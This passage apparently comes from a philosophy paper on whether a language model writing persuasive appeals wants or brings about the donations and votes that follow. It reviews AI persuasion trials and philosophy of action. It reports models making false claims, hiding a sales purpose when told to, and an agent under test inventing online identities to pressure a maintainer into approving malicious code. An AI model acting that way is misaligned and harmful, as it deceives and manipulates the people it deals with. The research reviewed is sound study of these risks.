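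In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants. Among those who rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it. Fading matters less for gifts than for opinions, because Save the Children keeps the money it has already received, while a change of opinion that fades before election day doesn't affect the vote.

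### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Most of the evidence is about opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of conversations between voters and AI before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American conversations moved people's preference between the candidates by "a couple of percentage points". Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect persisted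 after a month.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. In the United States, a conversation with a model that backed their own candidate raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100, and a conversation with a model that backed the opponent had no detectable effect. The standard conversation had no detectable effect on either candidate's supporters in Canada, and in Poland it had a detectable effect only on one candidate's supporters. The typical participant already put the likelihood at 99% or 100%, which left little room for an increase. The conversations had larger effects on which candidate people said they would choose. In Canada these effects were 8 to 10 points, compared with people whose model had backed the other candidate. But these were stated intentions, and people don't always vote as they say they will.

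Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured actions directly. In two trials, models spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page and submitted a name and email address. The table compares these participants with a control group that had a neutral chat and then the same chance to act, so the differences reflect the effect of persuasion and not just of being asked.

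| Action | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition (first trial) | 12.8 points more likely |
| Giving part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition | 4.9% more of the bonus |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation | 2.3 more clicks |
| Leaving that money with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 points more likely |
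| Signing the petition (second trial) | 19.7 points more likely |
| Directing 25 pence to the organisation instead of another charity | 6.1 points more likely |

Some of these effects are small, and the effect on clicking is doubtful because it came partly from a single petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it.

The researchers found no correlation in either trial between how much a version of the conversation changed opinions and how much it increased petition signing. With only 15 versions in the first trial and eight in the second, they could easily have missed a modest correlation. But opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

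Many of the extra signatures therefore came from what Feinberg would call easy triggers, in people whose own views gave them most of their reason to sign. The signatures still depended on the conversation, since the control group had just as many sympathisers and fewer of them signed, so a text can affect what people do without changing what they think.

In one shopping trial, a chatbot's sales talk changed which books people chose but had no detectable effect on how many people kept them. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, which is close to chance. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that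 only listed the sponsored books first, and rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them. By the same calculation as for the charity's letter, at least 63% of the people who chose a sponsored book after the sales talk would have chosen an unsponsored one from the search page. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book in every version of the trial.

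### What made the text more effective

The amount of information seems to be the main factor in changing people's opinions. In the experiments with debaters, the models wrote nearly 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the models' checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Among both human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims moved opinion further.

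The 2025 political trials had similar results. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried, while telling it to appeal to the reader's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. GPT-4o also moved opinion 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 52% more. This may be because a chatbot can answer a particular reader's doubts. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the setting.

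Information seems to influence people's actions less than their opinions. In the second petition trial, presenting facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

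We don't know why the model raised so much more for Save the Children than the canvassers did. It had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, and the people it talked with rated it above the canvassers on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire, perhaps because they felt convinced overall. The researchers did not repeat the donation experiment with a slowed-down model, so we can't tell whether the amount of information mattered there too.

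### False claims and hidden purposes

Premise 2 does not cover readers whom a false claim has misled, and false claims were common in these conversations. In the 2025 political trials, an automated fact-check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, about one of them false. The versions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive contained about 22 claims, six or seven of them false.

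The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no sign that false claims made the conversations more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The falsehoods may mostly be a by-product of making so many claims in one conversation.

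Participants were poor at spotting false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. This makes premise 2 hard to apply, because whether it covers a persuaded reader depends on which claims persuaded her and whether they were true. The trials can show this only on average.

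Readers may also not know the purpose behind a text, and the court in *Field* treated a decision made in that kind of ignorance as uninformed. Salvi and colleagues tested whether persuasion depends on readers not knowing the purpose. In one version of their trial, they warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose one, and the fall from 61.2% was not statistically significant. When they told the chatbot to hide its purpose, people were less likely to notice the promotion, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, fewer than when people had been warned.

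Participants in Lin and colleagues' election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Concealment and false claims affect whether premise 2 covers particular readers, but a model can substantially influence people who know it is trying to persuade them.

### A million letters

Suppose the charity expands its mailing. At the invented rates, a million letters bring in about 50,000 gifts, and a million similar people without letters give about 20,000, so the letters add about 30,000. If the readers decide independently, the gain will almost always lie between about 29,200 and 30,800, even though each reader is free to throw the letter away. That is a margin of less than 3% either way, compared with about a quarter for 10,000 letters.

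The rates are harder to predict, because a result from one setting is a poor guide to another. In the first petition trial, persuasion raised donations by an average of 4.9% of the bonus across eight organisations, including Save the Children. In the later trial for Save the Children alone, which used a different model and different instructions, the figure was 21.3%. A charity can still measure the rates for its own letters and rely on them as long as its readers and their circumstances stay much the same.

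Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of predictability in the 2025 political trials. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reader's belief would shift, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more. Tailoring arguments to the reader's age, politics, initial opinion and other personal details added less than half a point on average.

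Large numbers don't help when the outcome depends on one reader. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an agent that, while being tested, invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

With a million readers, however, we can consider the model's *policy*, meaning how it generally responds to requests of a certain kind. A policy of writing such letters makes a large and dependable difference to how much the charity receives, even if no single gift was assured. Each donor's decision helps explain why she gave, but the decisions alone don't explain why there were 50,000 gifts instead of 20,000, because the people who received no letter were just as free to give. The two groups differed in whether they received the letter, so on Lipton's view the letter is a cause of the extra gifts.

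A defender of premise 2 can reply that the total is just the sum of the individual gifts, so if the model caused none of them, it didn't cause the 30,000 extra gifts either. This reply is consistent, and predictability doesn't refute it. Glanville Williams accepted that persuasion can make an act very much more likely but still denied that it causes the act. But the defender then has to say that a policy can dependably add about 30,000 gifts without causing any of them. The defender also can't support premise 2 by saying that any reader might have refused, since the calculation already includes a 95% refusal rate.

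If we reject premise 2, predictability again links the policy to the money, but it doesn't show that the model's goal is for the charity to receive it. Sending a million letters also predictably produces complaints and waste paper, which nobody wants. In the trials, researchers told the models what to argue for, so the results measure how the text affected people, not what the models would have pursued without those instructions.

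## Acting through other people

The defender's reply about the million letters treats the total as a sum of single gifts, so it depends on his view of a single gift. That view gains plausibility from the undisputed fact that the donor gives the twenty pounds and the model does not. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the model did not bring about what follows from her giving. Philosophers of action have long asked how far a person's actions extend into the world, and their answers distinguish these two claims.

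### The accordion effect

In 1949 Hart argued that sentences about actions mainly serve to ascribe responsibility. Feinberg named the *accordion effect* in passing in a 1965 reply. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, repeats Feinberg's example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed Paul. Like an accordion, the description can expand to include more of what Peter's act caused or contract to include less.

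Donald Davidson gave the best-known explanation of why this works. Suppose that a woman comes home and flips a switch, which lights the room and alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, she has performed one action, moving her finger, and "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" both describe that action by its effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. The woman meant to turn on the light, but she didn't mean to alert the burglar because she didn't know he was there. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

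Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, deny that doing one thing by doing another is typically a single action. But this is a disagreement about how to count actions, and the woman lit the room on either view.

On Davidson's picture, a chatbot's action is producing the text, and everything afterwards is "up to nature", including the donor's decision and the bank's computers. So the decision isn't part of the model's action, just as the light bulb isn't part of the woman's. But she still lights the room, so we need a further reason to think that the donor's decision stops the model from bringing in the money.

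### Where the accordion stops

Michael Bratman pointed out in 2006 that Feinberg's accordion effect is limited by the verbs we have. In his account, when an act causes a change in something, there is often a transitive verb for causing that change, and the effect occurs only if that verb truly applies to the agent. "Kill" is the verb for causing death, so Peter killed Paul. But a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident has not "accidented" anyone, because English has no such verb.

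Sometimes the verb exists but describes only what the second person did, not what the first person did by prompting them. If I ask you to move your finger and you do, I have caused you to move it, but I have not moved it. I would have moved it if I had taken hold of it and bent it. Similarly, an appeal may cause a woman to give twenty pounds, but its writer has not given twenty pounds.

Davidson's version has no such limit, since it holds that "an agent causes what his actions cause". Bratman found Feinberg's reliance on vocabulary artificial by comparison. Fockner defends Feinberg on the grounds that he was using the accordion effect to try to show that ordinary sentences about actions often contain a hidden causal claim, and so ascribe responsibility. "Peter killed Paul" hides such a claim, while "Peter caused Paul's death" states it openly. If Fockner is right, Feinberg's limit concerns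 which sentences hide a causal claim, not how far causation reaches. The finger example then shows that the model does not give the money, but it does not support premise 2.

Verbs are an unreliable guide to whether someone can bring about an outcome through other people's choices. Several philosophers, including Davidson, think that "kill" excludes someone who works through another person's intentional act. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, asks whether Stalin killed Trotsky even though Ramón Mercader used the ice axe. "Raise money" has no such restriction, since canvassers raise money for Save the Children even though every donor could have refused. If verbs determined who brought about an outcome, premise 2 might be true of murder but would be false of fundraising.

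The concept of an action gives a better reason than vocabulary does for saying that the gift is not the model's act. Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, takes it to be part of that concept that my actions have me as their subject. If Riley tells a joke on the phone and someone else in the room laughs, the laughing is not something Riley does. Kelley adds that another person's laugh could not be my action however much control I had over it.

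This matters for the argument from the reader's decision. If the gift would be the donor's act however strongly the model influenced her, we cannot infer from its being her act how strong the influence was.

### Doing things and causing things

A defender of premise 2 might look for a deeper difference between doing something and causing it, and Hart and Honoré's comparison of the two suggests one. Steward calls the direct handling of objects, such as pushing or bending them, *simple doings*. We seldom use the word "cause" for these, and she contrasts them with *causings*. If the two differed in kind, bringing something about might be a matter of doing, and persuasion would then not count as bringing something about.

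Steward herself thinks that the simple doings are causings too. To bend a bar, for example, is to cause it to bend. One objection is that this starts an infinite regress. If every action consists of an earlier action that causes a result, then pushing a door requires an act of will that causes the arm to push, the act of will requires a still earlier action, and so on. Steward avoids the regress by saying that the agent causes the result, and that the action is the causing itself, not a prior event inside the agent. She makes a similar point about a printer. The carriage moves and the ink transfers, but it is the whole printer that prints the document. Since a printer chooses nothing, we don't have to decide whether a language model wants anything before we can say that it causes things in this sense.

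She explains that direct handling seems special because it is hard to interfere with. If someone is bending a bar in their hands, your best chance of preventing it is to stop the person. If they are trying to start a fire, you can leave them alone and throw water on the wood. The model's production of the text is like the bending of the bar, because you would have to interfere with the model or its computer to prevent it. The gift is more like the fire, because a friend could talk the donor out of it. But a plan that relies on damp wood is open to interference just as one that relies on free people is, and some people are harder to dissuade than others. This difference between doing and causing is therefore a matter of degree, close to Woodward's idea of sensitivity.

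Steward also distinguishes looking for factors that generally matter from looking for a particular cause. Someone who hears a knock at night wants to know who is at the door, not a law about the sound of struck wood. An agent can be the cause of a result even if it produces that kind of result only once. So a letter that fails with nearly everyone could still have caused one donor to give.

### Chains that run through someone else's intentions

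One part of the philosophy of action does seem to treat a second person's intentions as a barrier. According to the *causal theory of action*, a bodily movement is an intentional action if an intention, or a similar state that makes sense of the movement, causes it in the right way. Davidson showed why the condition "in the right way" is needed. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of causal connection a *deviant causal chain*.

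In 1979, Christopher Peacocke imagined a more elaborate case in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain and decides to stimulate the patient's nerves so that his body makes the intended movement. The movement depends on the patient's intention and matches it, but Peacocke denied that the patient had acted. He proposed that the chain from an intention to the behaviour "should not run through the intentions of another person".

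Out of context, this could be mistaken for premise 2. But John Bishop described an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant does this intentionally and could let go, so the causal chain runs through a second person's intentions, yet the patient still seems to move her own arm. Bishop thought feedback distinguished this case from Peacocke's. When we move, our brains normally receive information about how the movement is going and use it to adjust the movement. Bishop required that this information, if it goes to anyone, go to the person whose intention started the movement. The patient gets it in his case, whereas only the neurophysiologist does in Peacocke's.

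Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, thinks Peacocke's ban is arbitrary but doubts that Bishop has found the right replacement. A neurophysiologist who can carry a signal from the patient's brain to the patient's muscles can also carry one back, and the patient then meets Bishop's condition without any obvious gain in agency. The patient might also get feedback from mirrors and fake images, so that his movement matched his intention only by accident.

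More recent work applies these cases to manipulation. Derk Pereboom describes a case in which neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum begins to deliberate, making his reasoning more selfish and ensuring that he decides to murder Ms White. Pereboom holds that Plum acts intentionally but not freely. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum does not even act intentionally, because the neuroscientists intervene in his brain and guarantee the result, much as Peacocke's neurophysiologist does. He thinks a device that carried out its designer's intentions would have the same effect.

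If Buckareff is right, Plum's neuroscientists are not acting through another agent, because Plum performs no action. In ordinary persuasion, by contrast, the donor weighs the reasons in the appeal herself, and nothing guarantees that she will give, so her gift is an intentional act on either view.

The debate is only about whether a movement of someone's own body counts as his action. Aguilar notes that in ordinary dealings between people, the chain starts with one person's action and ends with someone else's. The model finishes producing the appeal before the donor reads it, so her intentions cannot make producing it any less the model's act. Peacocke's ban would at most prevent the gift from also being the model's act, which nobody claims it is. Extending the ban to outcomes that depend on other people's intentions would require a separate argument.

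### A truthful tip and a missed shot

Blomberg describes a case that meets every condition in premise 2. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, and knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, an armed robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, judging it 80% likely that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, finds Mouzone and shoots him dead. Nobody has lied to Omar or threatened him, and the conversation left him better informed. Stringer was counting on the truth to change Omar's belief, on the new belief to give Omar a reason to kill Mouzone, and on Omar to act on that reason.

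Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* offers a comparison in the case of the bad shot. Assassin A shoots at his victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same man, and B shoots him. If A had not fired, B would have slept on and the victim would have lived. So A wanted the death, acted to cause it, and made the difference to whether it happened, but he failed to hit the man as he had planned.

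Bernstein thinks A should be guilty only of an attempt, but standard legal definitions seem to make this a completed crime, because A had the intention, took the necessary steps, and got the result. Courts sometimes convict when a result comes about by an unplanned route, as in *Michael*, where a child gave the baby the poison. We also can't identify deviant chains by how unusual the means are. In another of Bernstein's examples, a missed shot startles a herd of water buffalo, which trample the victim. That is much stranger than a second gunshot, but both deaths depart from the plan.

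In both Blomberg's story and the story of the two assassins, a second killer's decision comes between the first man and the death, so that decision can't be what makes A's result a fluke. Stringer's plan relied on Omar's decision, whereas A's plan didn't involve B at all.

The charity's appeal can also lead to gifts in two different ways. A woman reads in it that a cheap operation can save someone's sight, and she gives for that reason. A man finds the same appeal so mawkish that he posts it online to mock it, and one of his followers sends the charity a thousand pounds to spite him. Both gifts depend on the text, but only the woman's comes about in the way an appeal is supposed to produce gifts, so the follower's gift, though larger, is much weaker evidence of what the appeal was for.

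### Causing an act without performing it

Blomberg's story is a problem for the causal theory of action. If actions are events with causes, and whatever causes an event also causes that event's effects, then Stringer's speaking caused Omar's shooting. It may seem to follow that the shooting was also Stringer's action. Philosophers can avoid this conclusion by denying that anyone can cause another person's action, or by stipulating that causal chains through another person don't count.

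Aguilar has proposed a way out that needs neither move and relies on Davidson's account of the accordion effect. On this account, Stringer's action was his speaking. We can describe the speaking by its effects and say that he got Omar to shoot, just as we can describe moving a finger as lighting a room. Describing it this way doesn't turn the movement of Omar's finger into something Stringer did. The shooting is an effect of Stringer's action, but it is Omar's own action. Aguilar suggests that we resist talk of causing other people's actions because we want to recognise each person's sphere of influence and keep it intact. His proposal keeps Omar's sphere intact because the shooting remains Omar's action.

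Responsibility is a further matter, and Blomberg sets out conditions that are jointly enough for it. A person is responsible for a basic act, such as speaking or moving a finger, if she

- controls it directly,
- knows what she is doing,
- understands its moral significance,
- can feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation, and
- did not acquire her motives through manipulation that bypassed her reasoning.

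She is also blameworthy if the act is wrong and shows ill will or a lack of concern. She is responsible for an outcome too if her act caused it and she intended and foresaw that the act would, or probably would, cause it in roughly the way it did. The condition "in roughly the way it did" excludes Assassin A.

Stringer can meet all these conditions when he talks to Omar, just as he could if he shot at Mouzone himself with an 80% chance of killing him. Blomberg concludes that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in either case. Omar is fully to blame too, because more blame for one man doesn't mean less for the other.

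One objection is that the plan is fragile. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that only the most robust cause of a result can be responsible for it, and that would usually be the second person's own intention. Blomberg replies with the example of a murderer who kills with absurdly complicated contraptions. A slip anywhere would save the victim, yet the murderer is plainly responsible when the contraption works. Blomberg thinks responsibility depends on whether the murderer could foresee how the death would come about. Grinfeld and colleagues found in experiments that people judge an agent more causally responsible when the connection is more robust, but Blomberg points out that the experiments did not separate robustness from the agent's ability to foresee the result.

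Blomberg's argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who denies this can say that Stringer is responsible only for speaking, but must then also say that a gunman is responsible only for moving his finger. A critic with a weaker objection might accept that Stringer is responsible for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, but not for Omar's action itself. Blomberg sees no substantive disagreement there, and answering the question about the charity's money requires only the claim about outcomes.

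We can't simply apply these conditions to a language model. It may have no moral feelings, and the step from act to outcome requires an intention, which a model may or may not have. But failing these conditions would only exempt the model from blame, and its text could still have caused the outcome. Stringer's words had to cause the death before he could be responsible for it, and whether they did doesn't depend on his having a conscience.

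### What it costs to deny the distinction

These debates support a distinction between performing an act and having someone else's act as an outcome of one's own. The reader, not the model, makes the gift, but the gift can still be an outcome of the model's act of producing the text. Whether it is depends on the case, since a donor like Anna would have given anyway.

Hardly anyone will accept that a canvasser personally makes every donation he solicits. Someone who rejects the distinction by saying that the gift is also the model's act would have to say that he does.

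The defender of premise 2 denies that the gift or the money can be an outcome of what the model did. He might argue that free acts have no outside causes, but as Blomberg objects, this makes it mysterious how we can do everyday things like ask a stranger for directions and get an answer. One can also believe that the will is undetermined without accepting that idea. Suppose that Stringer poisons Mouzone and Omar has the only antidote. It may be entirely up to Omar whether the poison kills, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of the death.

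On Fred Dretske's intermediate view, as Blomberg reports it, Stringer could cause Mouzone's death but not Omar's act of killing him. Blomberg thinks this view faces a decisive objection, but even if it were true, it would not support premise 2. The premise is about a state of the world, the charity's having the money, which corresponds to Mouzone's death rather than to Omar's act of killing him.

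The defender must also treat Stringer and Assassin A alike. Each man wanted someone dead and acted on that desire, and each time another person's free decision led to the death, so by premise 2 neither man brought it about. The defender can still say that Stringer predicted events better, but not that Stringer succeeded in bringing about the death he wanted while A was merely lucky. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that wanting something is a disposition to bring it about.

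## What bringing about an outcome has to mean in a theory of desire

In premise 1 of the numbered argument, "bring about" helps define wanting, and in premise 2 it describes something people can't do through other people's free decisions. The argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises. Someone could accept premise 2 as a claim about responsibility, or about how we use the word "cause", and still doubt that a theory of desire should use "bring about" in that sense. One way to test whether it should is to apply that sense to people whose wants nobody doubts.

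### Candidates, employers and beggars

A candidate for mayor knocks on doors for six months because she wants to win, but she can win only if thousands of people who are free to vote for someone else vote for her. An employer who advertises a job wants a good applicant to take it, but any applicant can turn it down. A beggar who holds out a cup wants coins, but other people have to decide to give them. If "bring about" has the same sense in both premises, none of these people's efforts manifests a want for what they are trying to get.

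That is plainly false, so premise 2 either is false or uses "bring about" in a different sense from premise 1. Either way, the argument about chatbots fails. This *parity argument* shows that if the beggar's cup manifests a want for money and the chatbot's appeal doesn't, the reason can't be that donors decide freely. It doesn't show that a chatbot wants anything.

Philosophers' own examples of desire include ends of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John, who wants Janet to love him and is therefore disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to make her love him. Frankish observes that we ask questions because we want to know something and believe the hearer may know the answer. The hearer can usually decline to reply, so on the defender's reading, even asking the way to the station would not manifest a desire to know the way.

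A defender of premise 2 might say that these people only wish for what they seem to want. Some action-based theorists already say this about apparent desires that no action could serve. In an example of Timothy Schroeder's, someone wants a committee to decide in his favour without his actions affecting the decision. Acting seems pointless, so some theorists conclude that he has a wish and not a desire. Others reply that he is disposed to act, although a moderately reasonable person is unlikely to act on that disposition.

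But an applicant who wants the committee to choose him might spend the weekend preparing for his interview. The committee is just as free in his case, but he thinks his preparation might help. His desire is more than a wish because he thinks acting could make a difference. If we called it a wish, we would need something else to explain why he prepared.

The defender might say instead that the candidate is disposed only to bring about something more immediate, such as voters hearing about her plans. She does want that, but as a means. If she learned that people who heard her plans were less likely to vote for her, she would stop talking about them, which she would have no reason to do if being heard were all she wanted.

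### Wanting something to be freely given

Sometimes another person's freedom is part of what we want. John presumably would not be content if a drug made Janet devoted to him. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, explain how a want can be selective in this way. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says she wants some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there, though she could drink it.

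Their argument relies on the principle that if someone has a desire that is satisfied whenever p is true, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring p about. Millie wants to drink milk, but she isn't disposed to drink the only milk she believes she can get, so not just any milk would satisfy her desire. Grant and Phillips-Brown call such a desire *ways-specific* because it is satisfied only if the wanted thing comes about in certain ways.

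An objector could say that Millie is speaking loosely and wants only *fresh* milk, much as a woman from a Paris suburb might tell people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that the woman would have to take her statement back if pressed, but Millie would not. Millie does want milk, and saying that she wants fresh milk just adds detail.

Suppose that John wants Janet's love only if she gives it freely. By premise 2, if she freely comes to love him, he has not brought it about. If he uses the drug, he brings about something other than what he wants. So he can't be disposed to bring about what he wants, and by premise 1 he doesn't want it. The same reasoning applies to a fundraiser who wants people's money only if they understand what they are giving to. A swindler who tricks the same donors out of the same sum would count as wanting their money, because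 premise 2 doesn't cover uninformed decisions. A theory of desire must be wrong somewhere if it implies that the swindler wants the money but the honest fundraiser doesn't.

### What the candidate believes about voters

Suppose the candidate for mayor believes that voters care most about potholes, but they actually care about rents, and she loses badly. Her campaign still manifested a desire to win, because it would have tended to win the election if she had been right about voters. Most of a candidate's beliefs about how to get what she wants are about people, and in Stalnaker's definition, her beliefs about what voters will choose have the same role as the thirsty man's belief that the well is full.

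If premise 2 used "bring about" in Stalnaker's sense, these beliefs would not help explain what she does. Whether voters cared about potholes or rents, they would decide freely, and so her campaign would not bring about her victory. But her belief about potholes explains why she had herself photographed next to one. To explain the campaign, we have to let her beliefs about other people's choices affect which of her acts count as tending to get her elected.

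Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Stalnaker's definition in this way to the Smallville character who wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count all this as part of a disposition to act in ways that would tend to produce a successful party, given what the character had observed. The guests were software too, so the example can't settle the question about human decisions. But it's hard to see why the character would no longer have the same aim if people had controlled the guests.

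### Explaining behaviour and assigning outcomes

Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary acts belongs to attributive inquiry, where we want to know whose doing an outcome was. But we usually ascribe desires in order to explain and predict what someone does. *Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational in light of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the Smallville character's day would be very hard to explain without the goal of a party, because little else connects its long list of conversations. That explanation doesn't depend on whose doing the party was, and it would be just as good if nobody had come.

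The nephew who hoped his uncle's cruise ship would sink shows how much the two inquiries can differ. He is not a murderer even if the ship sinks. His hope explains why he brought his uncle the brochures, whether or not the ship sinks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that Stalnaker picks out mental states by their roles in explaining behaviour. His definition of desire therefore has to help explain what people do, and it doesn't help the defender to object that a definition can use any causal notion. A sense of "bring about" that leaves six months of canvassing unexplained defeats the purpose of the definition. The definition needs only a weaker sense, on which someone's act manifests a want for p if it comes from a general disposition to act in ways that would make p more likely if her beliefs were true.

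This weaker sense also resolves the awkward cases of Stringer and Assassin A. Stringer's tip to Omar manifests his want for Mouzone's death because he correctly believed that it made the death likely. Assassin A's shot manifests his want too, because it would have killed the man if his aim had been as good as he thought. What the second assassin did afterwards doesn't affect what A wanted.

Philosophers disagree about whether to interpret language models in this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss models that use new names to refer to new things. If models had beliefs, desires and intentions, that would explain how such names refer. An interpretationist can ascribe these attitudes to a model if they explain its behaviour well, including what it would do in other circumstances. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The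 Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's text could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. Even if they are right, the donor can still read the appeal and give. Their objection is about the model's intentions, and it would apply equally to a model whose output moved money without any reader.

### When intention keeps the chain whole

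Anyone who takes premise 2 from the law also has to consider cases in which a person's intention preserves a causal link that would otherwise break, as the mother's did in *Michael*. These cases create the *circularity problem*. Suppose we argue that a model did not want the charity to have money because the donors' decisions broke the causal chain between its appeal and the payments. If intention can preserve the chain, we have to establish that the model didn't intend the payments before we can say that the chain is broken. But the lack of intention is most of what we were trying to show, so once we have established it, the broken chain adds little.

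The defender could try distinguishing intention from desire. According to Pineda-Oliva, an intention controls an action while it is under way, adjusting it in response to feedback, whereas a desire does not. We also can't hold incompatible intentions at the same time, though we constantly have incompatible desires. The defender could therefore show that the model had no intention to produce the payments, and then use the broken chain to rule out a desire for them. This is not strictly circular, but it adds very little, because the evidence against the intention already bears on what the model wanted, whether or not we invoke the law of causation. That evidence might be, for example, that the model ignored news about which appeals were working.

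The defender could also drop the legal exceptions and go back to the fire in the bracken. Hart and Honoré's verdict there doesn't depend on what A intended, so it avoids the circularity. But if A did hope to burn the forest down, then in the defender's favourite example a man wants an outcome, acts to get it, and loses his causal role when someone else intervenes, even though his desire hasn't changed.

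### Evidence from direct pursuit

A better argument for the defender is that people pursue their ends directly as well as through others. The beggar also picks up coins from the pavement and spends them on food. Picking up a coin doesn't depend on anyone else's decision, so it is good evidence that he wants money, and it helps us interpret his holding out the cup. A model that can only write text gives us no evidence of this kind.

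In a thought experiment known as Radioman, a demon implants a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on every radio within reach, but not in order to hear anything. Critics of action-based theories of desire say that he doesn't want to turn radios on, so a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Pineda-Oliva thinks he does want to, and that the case seems odd only because the action has no further purpose. He changes the story so that the demon gives the man a disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, the man turns on a radio, opens the window to let in traffic noise, or sings. It's now natural to say he wants noise, because many different acts serve the same end.

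Pineda-Oliva contrasts desires with habits, which always produce the same sort of behaviour in response to a specific stimulus. For example, he has paced up and down when answering the phone since he was a child. A chatbot that writes appeals for the charity when asked, and shows no other sign of interest in it, may seem more like Pineda-Oliva pacing on the phone than like the man who seeks noise.

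Unlike the pacing, the man's behaviour is varied. Varied behaviour doesn't have to include direct action. The candidate can do nothing to elect herself except cast her own vote, and we know that she wants to win from the range of ways she tries to influence other people. A text-only model could show a similar range if it gave figures to a sceptical reader and suggested that a reader who said he had no money to spare ask his employer to donate. When there is no direct pursuit, we lose one good source of evidence of desire and have to rely more on the rest.

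### The user's own wishes

The fundraiser asked for the appeal because she wants money for the charity. Her wish explains why the text exists and much of its content. It also helps explain the donations, because she chose the mailing list and may have phoned the larger donors herself. Good appeals and large donations could therefore occur together for years even if the model wanted neither. Similarly, a translator who puts a letter asking for money into French may serve the sender's purpose perfectly without caring whether anyone donates.

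This reply is stronger than the one about the donors' freedom because it offers a rival explanation of the model's behaviour. But the fundraiser's wish could also explain the text by causing a desire in the model. Pineda-Oliva notes that one desire can cause more specific ones, as when wanting to be rich leads someone to want to invest in stocks, and then to want to open an account with a broker. A human assistant who wants to help the fundraiser may likewise come to want her appeal to succeed.

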